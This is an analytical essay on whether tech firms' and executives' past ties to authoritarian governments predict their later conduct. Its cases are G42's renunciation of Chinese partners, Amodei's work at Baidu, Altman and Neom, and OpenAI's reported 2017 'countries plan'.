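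The earlier ties were still useful for predicting the kind of trouble that followed. Google's later controversy was again about censored search, and Nokia's was again about interception. This fits the finding that behaviour is steadier across similar situations, but there is also the simpler reason that governments ask search companies to censor results and network companies to help with interception, whatever those companies did in the past.

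### Were checkable promises kept more often?

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010: stop censoring search in China | Yes, by using the site | Kept in public, but Google secretly developed a censored replacement |
| Telia, 2015: leave Eurasia | Yes, the sales were public | Kept by 2020 |
| Nokia Siemens Networks, 2010: supply no more monitoring centres | Partly, through customers and leaks | No known breach |
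| Meta, 2019: no data centres in countries that violate rights | Mostly, though "violate" is open to argument | No clear breach |
| Yahoo, 2008: follow GNI's principles | Only through confidential assessments | Passed, but reportedly searched all incoming email |
| Nokia, 2016: try to prevent sales likely to infringe rights | Hardly, since the reviews are internal | Disputed over Russia |

The companies kept the promises in the first four rows better than those in the last two. This may be partly because those promises could be checked, and a company that expects to be caught has more to lose by breaking its word. But keeping the checkable promises also mostly meant giving up less. Nokia Siemens Networks renounced a business it had already sold, Telia wanted to leave markets that had brought it a criminal investigation, and Meta had no prospect of a data centre in China.

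Undiscovered breaches distort the comparison in the other direction. Everyone would have known if Telia had kept its Uzbek subsidiary, but probably nobody outside Nokia would have found out if its reviewers had approved a dangerous sale. The real gap between the two kinds of promise may therefore be larger than the table shows.

Dragonfly also shows that outsiders can check what a company has launched much more easily than what it is preparing. Until August 2018, anyone testing Google's search service would have concluded that the company still intended to keep its 2010 promise.

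### Why five famous cases can't give a rate

None of the five companies is known to have completed the same kind of deal with the same government again, a known repeat rate of 0%. But Google, Nokia and Meta each later made or seriously planned a deal in the same field with an authoritarian government, so the rate is 60% if those cases count as repeats.

A larger problem is that these companies are well known partly because of what happened later. Many others have sold equipment to an authoritarian government or run a service under its laws, and then done nothing that made the news. Journalists rarely write about a company that declined a second contract. This is selection bias, where the outcome being studied affects which cases enter the sample.

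An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 200 companies with a past tie, 20 later do something similar, a true rate of 10%. Half of those 20 become famous, but only 5% of the other 180 do. The famous cases are then 10 companies that repeated their conduct and 9 that did not, so a reader who knew only these would put the rate at 53%. In terms of odds:

odds among famous cases = true odds × (share of repeaters that become famous / share of the others that become famous)

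In this example, the true odds that a company is a repeater are 1 to 9, but repeaters are ten times as likely to become famous, so the odds among famous cases are 10 to 9. Nobody knows how much more likely repeaters really are to become famous, so one can't simply correct for the difference.

Even without this bias, five cases would be too few to estimate how often companies repeat their conduct. If three companies in a random sample of five had done so, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. Researchers would still have to compare that rate with the rate among similar companies without such ties.

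A better study would use a list of companies made before anyone knew how they would behave. The firms that negotiated with Iran in 2016 would be a reasonable start, since reporters listed them at the time and included companies that attracted little attention afterwards. GNI's members are a more convenient group because assessors have already examined them. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, fifteen were due for review in the 2024/25 round. But companies join GNI voluntarily, so those with the most to hide may be missing.

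## Does renouncing a tie make a company reliable? The case of G42

In December 2023 G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, promised to give up its Chinese partners because its American partners wanted it to. A senior Emirati official controls G42, so the company was renouncing its ties to one authoritarian state while still tied to another. The United States has since let it buy some of the most advanced AI chips.

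### G42 and its chairman

G42 is a holding company founded in 2018 whose subsidiaries run data centres and apply AI to energy, mapping and health care. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who chairs MGX, is also G42's chairman and controlling shareholder (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). There is therefore little room to dispute who controls G42, though who really controls MGX is debatable. G42's other shareholders include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala.

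G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati. He previously worked for DarkMatter, an Emirati firm accused of hacking and mass surveillance. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a field study by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

Xiao is also the reported link between G42 and ToTok, a messaging app that Apple and Google removed from their stores in December 2019. *American National Security FOR SALE*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, repeats a New York Times account that he once ran an app that American intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati spying tool. The agencies believed the Emirati government used it to track users' movements and conversations. ToTok's makers denied this, and outsiders can't examine the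 intelligence.

The ToTok and DarkMatter allegations are about spying on users and dissidents, so they would still be worrying even if G42 had cut every link with China.

### The break with China

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that American officials feared G42 could pass advanced technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, had supplied much of G42's infrastructure. The Decoder reported that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Tahnoon. Officials also feared that G42's work with the Chinese genetics company BGI could let China obtain Americans' genetic data.

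Xiao announced the break days later. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times (quoted in Confino, 2023). He said that G42 could not deepen its relationship with its American partners while doing much more with its Chinese ones. He added that the Chinese companies were not leaders in AI anyway.

Xiao was explaining a business decision and didn't claim that working with Huawei had been wrong. In January 2024 the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained to the Commerce Department about G42's Chinese links. G42 replied that such partnerships were standard practice among global technology companies, Space War reported.

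G42 also owned shares in Chinese companies, including about $100 million of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its investment arm said in February 2024 that it had sold all its Chinese investments. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other firms in November 2023. This account is hard to reconcile with Xiao's statement that the company had to choose, or with a Bloomberg report of April 2024 that G42 was still selling such stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology.

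### What Microsoft's investment secured

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The Biden administration had held up the investment until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief by FDD, another Washington institute.

Microsoft and G42 also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is between the two companies, although they consulted both governments closely (Soliman, 2024, *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology*). The table combines the agreement's general pledges with more specific terms that CSIS takes from press reports. The last column is partly inferred from who had access.

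| G42's promise | Made to | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei's equipment | The US government | Microsoft staff who visited the sites, and US officials |
| Follow US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI | Microsoft, which made the same promise | Microsoft, whose president joined G42's board |
| Not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance | Microsoft | Microsoft, in data centres it operates |
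| Ask before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces | Microsoft | Mainly Microsoft |
| Protect the data centres Microsoft operates | Microsoft | Contractors of the US Defense Department, who audit them |

Microsoft does most of the checking in this arrangement, and it has mixed motives. A leak of American technology could badly damage its standing with the US government, but reporting a breach would put its investment at risk. The ban on surveillance covers only G42's use of Microsoft's technology.

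The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre in late 2024, on a trip the Emirati embassy helped to arrange. G42 and Microsoft told them that the centre's security matched normal American commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence against this. But they doubted whether commercial security would be enough against a determined state, and said they would need much more technical detail to judge. A G42 executive complained that the cost of compliance was driving customers to less strict competitors. If so, G42 was giving up some business to keep its promises.

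### The arguments over the deal

In June 2024, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra defended Microsoft's investment in G42 because it pushed out Huawei. He said that Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where the United States has a strong military or economic presence (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). Soliman adds that the UAE might turn to Beijing for technology that Washington refused to supply.

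The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was more worried about where the technology would end up. Its *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024) accepts that the deal could benefit American business and relations with the UAE, but warns that it could open a back door to China's surveillance state and military research. The committee said that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military and human rights abuses, and that the UAE's president had visited China that spring and described AI as an area for closer cooperation. The committee's chairman and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked the intelligence agencies for a formal assessment of G42's Chinese ties.

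Neither Chhabra's argument nor the committee's depends on whether G42 is trustworthy. In Chhabra's argument, the United States gains some influence if Microsoft replaces Huawei as the supplier, even over a partner with no loyalty to it. In the committee's, China could obtain the technology through a customer or a spy. Much therefore depends on the quality of the safeguards, which neither side could demonstrate in public.

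### The missile allegation

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 about technology passing from G42 to China. Sevastopulo (2025), in *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed*, gives a different number of sources for each part of the story:

- Six people familiar with the intelligence said that China used technology allegedly transferred by G42 to upgrade long-range missiles fired from fighter jets.
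- Two of them said that the technology went to Huawei.
- One of those two and another person identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17.
- Two people said that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight.

G42 rejected "false and defamatory allegations" and said the claim that it had leaked technology to Huawei was baseless. Huawei called the claim "entirely untrue". A few officials were cautious about the intelligence at the time, and officials disagreed about whether G42 knew how China would use the technology. The newspaper could not establish whether G42 knew, and found no evidence that the transfer would have broken any law.

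Six sources are good evidence that the intelligence existed but weaker evidence that it was correct, because all six may have been describing the same reports. FDD calls G42's involvement unconfirmed, although it wanted the government to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. The Senate Democrats describe what G42 supplied as US technology, whereas Sevastopulo reported in the newspaper that its exact nature was unclear.

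The alleged transfer took place in 2022 or earlier, at least a year before Xiao announced the break with China. If it happened, it shows what G42 was willing to do, or failed to prevent, while it still worked openly with Huawei, but not that G42 broke its later promise. The administration already had this intelligence when it allowed Microsoft's investment, though the public didn't learn of it until 2025.

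G42's denial is more recent, made in 2025, and outsiders can't tell whether it was false. If the intelligence is right and G42 knew it, the false denial would be a reason to doubt the company's other assurances.

### Did G42 keep its promise?

There is fairly good evidence that G42 removed Chinese hardware. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched workers strip out Huawei equipment and discard it. The cost to G42 is less clear. A G42 representative valued the scrapped Chinese hardware at $1.7–2 billion, but the company admitted that a sizable portion had already lost much of its value. According to a summary by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, The Wall Street Journal later reported that G42 had valued the Huawei equipment at about $150 million. The larger figure may include equipment from other suppliers or use original prices. Before the break, G42 had told The New York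 Times that it was trying to replace its old equipment with Microsoft's help, so it would probably have borne some of the cost anyway.

The sale of the Chinese shares is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the shares went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS considers this more of a reorganisation than a true divestment. G42 can say it no longer owns the shares, but Tahnoon, its chairman, still has an interest in how those Chinese companies do.

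The Wall Street Journal's account also contains the most direct evidence about G42's promises to distance itself from China. In 2023 the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether Tahnoon and G42 could be trusted with advanced chips. When American intelligence found information that contradicted these promises, Gannon hinted at the problems to the company and Emirati leaders. This let them fix the problems before they became diplomatic obstacles, according to a Romanian summary, Adevărul's *Spionul american care a deschis porțile Emiratelor Arabe către tehnologia SUA*. G42 later tightened its compliance rules, and Tahnoon accepted outside checks, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*.

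If this account is right, G42 did not fully keep its promise at first, but responded when someone noticed. Gannon's hints may have been a good way to get the company to comply, but they were a poor way to learn what it would do unobserved, because they let it know it was being watched. Some American officials thought Gannon had grown too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped Washington overlook continuing links with China. He left the CIA in 2025 and now introduces American businesspeople to Emirati officials.

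Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a Chinese organisation has used American chips through G42 since then. That is only mildly reassuring, because customers can use chips remotely. Other Emirati companies still work with Chinese suppliers. For example, the state telecoms company e& agreed in February 2024 to work with Huawei on infrastructure that included data centres. CSIS lists e& as the owner of 40% of Khazna, G42's data-centre business. Other companies' deals do not break G42's promise, which was to end its own Chinese partnerships.

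### The chip approvals

The United States gave G42 access to advanced chips in stages.

| Date | US decision | What it meant for G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Reportedly licensed chips for a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE | No chips of its own |
| May 2025 | Reached a preliminary agreement on up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE | A planned share of 100,000 a year |
| October 2025 | Issued the first licence after the agreement | No chips |
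| November 2025 | Authorised exports directly to G42 | 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips |
| July 2026 | Removed the licence requirement for G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licences needed for 270 days |

Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* describes the first licence, and the figure of 35,000 comes from the Senate Democrats. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains the conditions of the 2026 rule. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" when the 270 days end in April 2027, they must apply for a new approval, and officials would then consider each applicant's ability to comply and its track record.

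These approvals don't prove that G42 is reliable, because the Commerce Department gave broader reasons for the 2026 rule. It cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*. The department also mentioned the UAE's commitment to preventing the misuse of American technology, but a country can be a valuable military ally even if one of its companies is careless with chips.

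The approvals may also involve a conflict of interest. Shortly before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Xiao later joined its board. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks, CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Nobody has shown that the investment bought the approvals, but because of it, the approvals are weaker evidence that officials were satisfied with G42's conduct.

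### What keeps the promise in force

G42's renunciation shows that it responds to incentives. A company that had come to distrust Beijing would have dropped Huawei in 2023, but so would one that only wanted Nvidia's chips, so the announcement is little evidence of G42's motives. G42 also gave up too little, compared with what it hoped to gain, for the move to be strong evidence of sincerity. Critics who expect G42 to return to Huawei because the two once worked together overlook how much more the company now has to lose.

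A company that cares only about its own interests will keep a promise as long as:

p × q × L > g

Here p is the probability that someone detects a breach, q is the probability that the United States then punishes it, L is what the company would lose, and g is what it would gain from the breach. Suppose that losing access to American chips would cost G42 $10 billion and that secretly helping a Chinese partner would earn it $1 billion. If p and q are both 50%, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, which exceeds the gain, so G42 keeps its promise. If q falls to 10%, the expected loss is $0.5 billion and G42 breaks its promise, even with the same people at the company. These figures are invented, but each term corresponds to something observers can watch.

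The loss, L, depends on America's technological lead. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that this lead was the main reason they were willing to drop Chinese AI technology. If Chinese companies could supply comparable chips in large numbers, G42 would have much less reason to keep its word.

Detection depends on the checks in place. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced rules that extend export controls to some kinds of remote access. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls them a major step but an incomplete solution, because data centres in the Gulf must also be able to find out who their customers are and who owns them. She argues that G42's statements matter less than whether outsiders can verify its operations, ownership and partnerships.

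Punishment may be the weakest part of the arrangement. The United States now relies on the UAE as a military partner, and Emirati funds such as MGX have invested heavily in American AI developers. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) argues that these investments give Washington a big incentive to keep supplying chips. If Gannon's hints are typical, officials may also prefer to have a breach corrected quietly rather than punish it. The April 2027 deadline helps because G42's access will lapse unless the company meets the rule's conditions, without officials having to decide to revoke it.

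Becoming an American company could change more than the renunciation did, but export lawyers don't know what that requirement means. Registering G42 in an American state might change very little. If American investors bought a majority and Tahnoon gave up control, the Emirati government would lose much of its power over the company. People familiar with the discussions have said that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all the requirements.

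That change would probably be expensive, because G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep their data under their own control. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored. Accepting that loss would be stronger evidence of commitment than scrapping old servers was, although G42 would still be doing it to keep its chips.

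## Why might an old job, board seat or contract say little?

Dario Amodei worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, for about a year from November 2014. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). It would have been badly wrong to infer from his job at Baidu that he would be soft on the Chinese government.

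One failed prediction doesn't make old affiliations useless as evidence, but there are general reasons to expect them to mislead. Each reason applies more strongly to some ties than to others.

### What Amodei did at Baidu

The simplest defence of an old job is that working for a company doesn't mean endorsing the state that regulates it. This defence assumes that the company hired the person for their skills, and that the person took the job for reasons unrelated to the government, such as the colleagues or the equipment.

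Both assumptions fit Amodei. He had been studying proteins in and around tumours at Stanford and had come to think that biology was too complex for people to understand without AI. Big Technology (2025) reports that he considered founding a company, then leaned towards Google. But Baidu had given Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, $100 million to build a team, and Ng approached him.

Amodei worked at Ng's laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, on Deep Speech, which used a single neural network to convert speech to text. According to Cheng (2026), in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？*, a history published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, Deep Speech beat Google's, Bing's and Apple's systems on public test data. Amodei noticed that results improved smoothly as the team added data, computing power and larger models. This observation contributed to the "scaling laws" that AI developers now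 use to predict how much better a bigger model will be.

The laboratory's main rival was a speech team in Beijing that had far better data from Baidu's own users. Cheng writes that the Beijing team narrowly won an internal contest, but Baidu put that team under Ng. Deep Speech never replaced most of the company's existing speech system.

HK01's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪* (2026) reports that Amodei moved to Google in 2015. In The Standard's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), his former colleague Greg Diamos says that Amodei openly disagreed with Baidu's direction until he no longer thought it worth staying. Big Technology blames the laboratory's collapse on turf battles and "meddling from powerbrokers in China". Those powerbrokers could be government officials, but Cheng's account of office rivalry makes Baidu's own executives more likely. Nobody in these accounts says that Amodei left over censorship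 or repression, so they aren't evidence that he took a stand on principle.

One objection to this defence is that some jobs do serve the state. Baidu censors its search results, and speech recognition can help a government monitor phone calls. Amodei's job would matter a great deal if he had built a censorship filter or decided how to answer police demands for users' data. None of these accounts describes such work, so the defence succeeds almost completely for a researcher in a Californian laboratory.

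### What his critics actually cite

Amodei's prominent critics make surprisingly little use of his former job at Baidu. One commentator, in genaiassembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, sees "a hint of hypocrisy" in him but mentions the job only as background. The commentator bases the charge on two of Amodei's essays, one about using AI to relieve disease and poverty and another about keeping American chips from China.

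In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, the nationalist commentator Hu (2026) calls Amodei the most anti-China figure in American AI, citing the policies Amodei supports now. Global Times, the state-run newspaper Hu once edited, takes a similar line. In its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Liu Shaoshan, a researcher who once worked with Amodei, says AI companies gain influence and higher valuations by portraying AI as dangerous. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie".

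These critics are right to concentrate on the present. To show that Amodei is a hypocrite, they would need to find a principle he professed and broke, and working for the Chinese company Baidu in 2014 doesn't break the principle he states now. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he said he was concerned about authoritarian government "wherever" it exists, and that his view would be completely different if China had become more liberal. He wants the United States to be about two years ahead so that it can spend perhaps six months of that lead making its models safe. None of this implies that it was wrong to build a speech recogniser when AI had little military value. Still, he gave these reasons a decade after joining Baidu, so they don't establish what he thought at the time.

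A critic looking for inconsistency should ask Amodei about another part of the same interview before asking about Baidu. He told ChinaTalk that American companies should rent their models to Chinese users for purposes such as drug development, while blocking military uses. Yet Anthropic refused to serve customers in China at all, and later that year it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies abroad. He may, however, have been describing a future arrangement.

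The job also adds almost nothing to what his recent record shows about his attitude to Beijing. He says that restricting Claude in China cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions*. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that by early 2026 Beijing regarded Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company. In September he again called for keeping the chip restrictions, and China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). His motive may be principle, commercial advantage or both, and a year at Baidu doesn't help to show which.

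### People and organisations change

A company's old ties become less informative as the people who made them leave. Suppose that a contract signed today would raise the probability that a company is unscrupulous from 50% to 80%. Suppose too that 15% of its decision-makers leave each year, and that their replacements are no better or worse than average. After ten years about 20% of the original group remains (0.85 multiplied by itself ten times). If s is the chance that the company still has the character that the contract revealed, then:

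probability now = s × 80% + (1 − s) × 50%

If s is 20%, the result is 56%, so the old contract has lost most of its value as evidence. These figures are invented, and a real company could differ in either direction. A founder with voting control may never leave. Managers also tend to hire people like themselves, in which case the replacements are not average and the contract stays informative for longer.

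People can change their minds, sometimes because of what the tie taught them. The writer Arthur Koestler joined the German Communist Party in 1931 and travelled through the Soviet Union. He left the party in 1938 and two years later published *Darkness at Noon*, one of the best-known novels against Stalinism. His experience had made him a better-informed opponent than most people who had never joined, so anyone who expected an apologist in 1940 because of his past membership would have been wrong.

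The evidence doesn't support the same story about Amodei. He worked in California, and the recorded disagreements were about the company's direction.

Anyone can claim to have changed. The claim is convincing when the person said what they had got wrong, gave something up, and did so before they were under pressure. Koestler, for example, broke with his friends and his cause. An executive who criticises a regime only after their contract with it has expired has shown much less. The passage of time alone is therefore a good reason to discount an organisation's old ties if its leadership has changed, but a weaker reason to discount an individual's.

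### What was ordinary in 2014

A tie that looks suspicious now may have been unremarkable when it began. Around 2010, the American government encouraged scientific links with China. It opened a joint clean energy research centre with Beijing in 2009, renewed the two countries' science agreement in 2011, and ran a campaign to send 100,000 American students to China.

Baidu's shares traded in New York, and the company competed for researchers much as its American rivals did. In 2012 it bid against Google, Microsoft and the British laboratory DeepMind for a small company founded by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students, including Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. According to Cheng, the price reached $44 million before Hinton chose Google, partly because a back problem made trips to China difficult. Without that problem, Hinton and Sutskever might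 have joined Baidu, and it would have been a mistake to infer anything about either man's politics from that.

When many people have the same tie, it hardly distinguishes one from another, just as investment from a fund can't be used to rank the companies that all accepted it. Working with a Chinese company in 2014 was ordinary at the time, so it doesn't suggest that someone had unusual sympathy for the Chinese government.

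Official encouragement is a weaker answer to moral criticism. It shows that a tie was common, but a common tie can still be harmful. China's censorship was well known in 2014, since Google had withdrawn its search service over it four years earlier. The argument also fails if the tie continues after circumstances change. In 2017 China passed a law requiring organisations to support its intelligence work. A researcher who left a Chinese laboratory in 2015 could not have taken that law into account, but one who joined in 2020 could.

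### The form of guilt by association

Guilt by association is an argument of this form:

1. X has a bad trait.
2. Y is associated with X.
3. Therefore Y has the trait.

It doesn't follow that Amodei approves of suppressing dissent just because the Chinese Communist Party suppresses it and he is associated with the party through a company under its authority.

A past association can still be evidence of a trait if people with that trait are more likely than others to form such ties. Peng Xiao's time at DarkMatter is stronger evidence than Amodei's at Baidu because DarkMatter was accused of hacking and surveillance, which people also fear from G42, the company Xiao now runs.

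Evidence also weakens quickly along a chain of associations. For example, a person's values might correlate at 0.3 with their employer's, and the employer's at 0.3 with the government's. If the person and the government are connected only through the employer, their values correlate at 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A link through a shareholder's former business partner is therefore usually too weak to matter. The exception is a chain of control, because a parent company can give orders to a subsidiary's subsidiary.

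### When ancestry stands in for conduct

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows how damaging it can be to judge people by their associations. The department began it in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and trade secret theft. Some of its targets were spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aviation technology. But prosecutors also charged many academics with failing to disclose Chinese affiliations, without accusing them of passing on secrets.

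In 2021 MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 cases that it linked to the US Justice Department's China Initiative. Of the 148 defendants, 130 were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted, although many cases were still open because the accused were abroad. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for allegedly hiding Chinese links in an application for government funding. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after officials at the funding agency said that he hadn't been obliged to disclose them. A judge acquitted another engineer, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, but by then Hu had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest.

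The policy was meant to protect American research, but it also harmed people who had not been charged and gave some researchers reasons to leave. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond, and hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic probably added to the fear.

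When the department ended the initiative in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said his review had found no prosecution based on bias. But he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with Chinese ties more harshly.

Such a programme catches so many innocent people because the offence is rare and the warning sign is much more common. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of 100,000 researchers with links to China pass on secrets. Investigators look for irregular paperwork and find it in 16 of the 20 and in 2% of everyone else. They will then suspect 16 guilty people and about 2,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of their suspects will be innocent.

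Ancestry and nationality are worse evidence than a job or a contract because nobody chooses them. What a person did is more useful. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was convicted in 2021 of lying to investigators about his paid work for a university in Wuhan. His lie was more informative than the work itself, and would have been just as informative if he had been born in Wuhan.

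AI companies can also be tempted to generalise about Chinese people. When ChinaTalk's interviewer asked Amodei why Chinese researchers would want to work for him, he replied that "this isn't about Chinese people versus American people" and that he welcomed them. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some Chinese engineers are starting to conclude that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates the American AI community, though that community includes Huang, who wants to sell China chips, as well as Amodei, who doesn't.

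### Telling engagement from an excuse

Some people work with authoritarian governments because they hope to help the population or moderate the rulers. A tie formed for that reason may reflect well on them. This argument holds only if the project does some good that the rulers can't keep for themselves, or if the outsider has enough influence to change what the rulers do.

In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, published a code for American companies in apartheid South Africa. It required desegregated workplaces and equal pay for equal work, and consultants graded the companies that signed. In 1985 Sullivan gave the South African government two years to abolish apartheid, and when it did not, he called on American companies to leave. Critics thought his code had given companies an excuse to stay, and they may have been right about its effects. But his motive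 is hard to doubt, because he had said what would count as failure and then acted on it.

When a company is making an excuse for working with a dictatorship, the expected benefit is usually vague, nobody sets a date for judging it, and no outcome would lead the company to withdraw. It also helps to check whether the company takes on similar work in poor dictatorships that can't pay well. Private persuasion is harder to assess because outsiders can't distinguish an adviser who criticises a ruler in confidence from one who never criticises him. They needn't assume the worst, but they have no reason to give an adviser credit for arguments they can't confirm took place.

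### Altman and Neom

In October 2018 Saudi Arabia named Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to the advisory board of Neom, its planned desert city. Jamal Khashoggi had disappeared in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul days earlier. Altman told The Intercept that he was suspending his involvement "until the facts regarding Jamal Khashoggi's disappearance are known". He added that he still believed in building smart cities.

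Altman's statement did not condemn the Saudi government and left him room to return, so it was more limited than the departure in protest that Powers describes. He still did more than some others on the list. Tim Brown, head of the design firm IDEO, declined to take part, but a person close to the board told The Intercept that other members were inclined to stay. The suspension is therefore mild evidence in Altman's favour, though he probably gave up little, because a seat beside the crown prince's other advisers had suddenly become an embarrassment.

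In February 2021 American intelligence agencies published their assessment that the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. In May 2025 news reports listed Altman among the American executives who joined President Trump at a lunch with the crown prince in Riyadh. Attending a lunch is a much smaller commitment than advising a project, and Altman isn't known to have returned to Neom's board. But his attendance suggests that he had objected to the association during a crisis and had not decided to avoid the crown prince permanently.

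| | Amodei at Baidu | Altman and Neom |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | A commercial company under Chinese law | A state project led by the crown prince |
| Role | Junior researcher | Prominent adviser |
| What he contributed | Technical work | Advice and reputation |
| Why he stopped | Disagreement over the company's direction | The Khashoggi case |
| Later conduct | Campaigned against chip sales to China | Attended a lunch with the crown prince |

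Altman's position at Neom is more informative than Amodei's job at Baidu. The Saudi ruler personally controlled Neom, and part of what Altman had to offer it was his name. Altman was already successful and had little need of the position, whereas Amodei was new to AI and needed somewhere to learn it. Jamal Khashoggi's killing also forced Altman to weigh an opportunity against a grave wrong, and nothing comparable seems to have happened to Amodei at Baidu.

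More informative evidence isn't necessarily more damning. Altman's conduct in 2018 suggests he will step back from an authoritarian partner when a scandal breaks, and his conduct in 2025 suggests he may return once it fades. An explanation of what changed his mind, or a condition he set before meeting the crown prince, would make the second inference much weaker.

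## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's dealings with authoritarian governments show?

Altman joined Neom's board and Amodei worked at Baidu as individuals. The companies' own dealings are better evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because the people in charge made those decisions. Both companies have accepted money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. OpenAI is also building in Abu Dhabi, and in 2017 its executives reportedly discussed getting China, Russia and other powers to compete to fund it.

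### OpenAI's "countries plan"

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, part of which goes back to 2017. OpenAI was then a small non-profit laboratory, and Amodei, who worked there, had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid an AI arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO.

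Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, a co-founder who later became Altman's second-in-command, didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors. According to several interviews and documents from the time, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could instead enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war.

Staff came to call this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described its aim as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would pay OpenAI for fear of what its rivals might gain by paying, even if all the governments would have preferred that nobody paid.

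Executives raised the approach with at least one potential donor and explained it at a company meeting, according to The New Yorker. They abandoned it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting.

OpenAI says that nobody took such a plan seriously. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the company as saying that "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations.

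The New Yorker's evidence is fairly strong. Hedley and Clark gave their names, other people involved supported parts of the story, and the reporters reviewed documents from the time. Both witnesses have reasons to think badly of OpenAI, since Clark later co-founded Anthropic and Hedley later organised a public campaign against OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, but the documents were written before either of these events.

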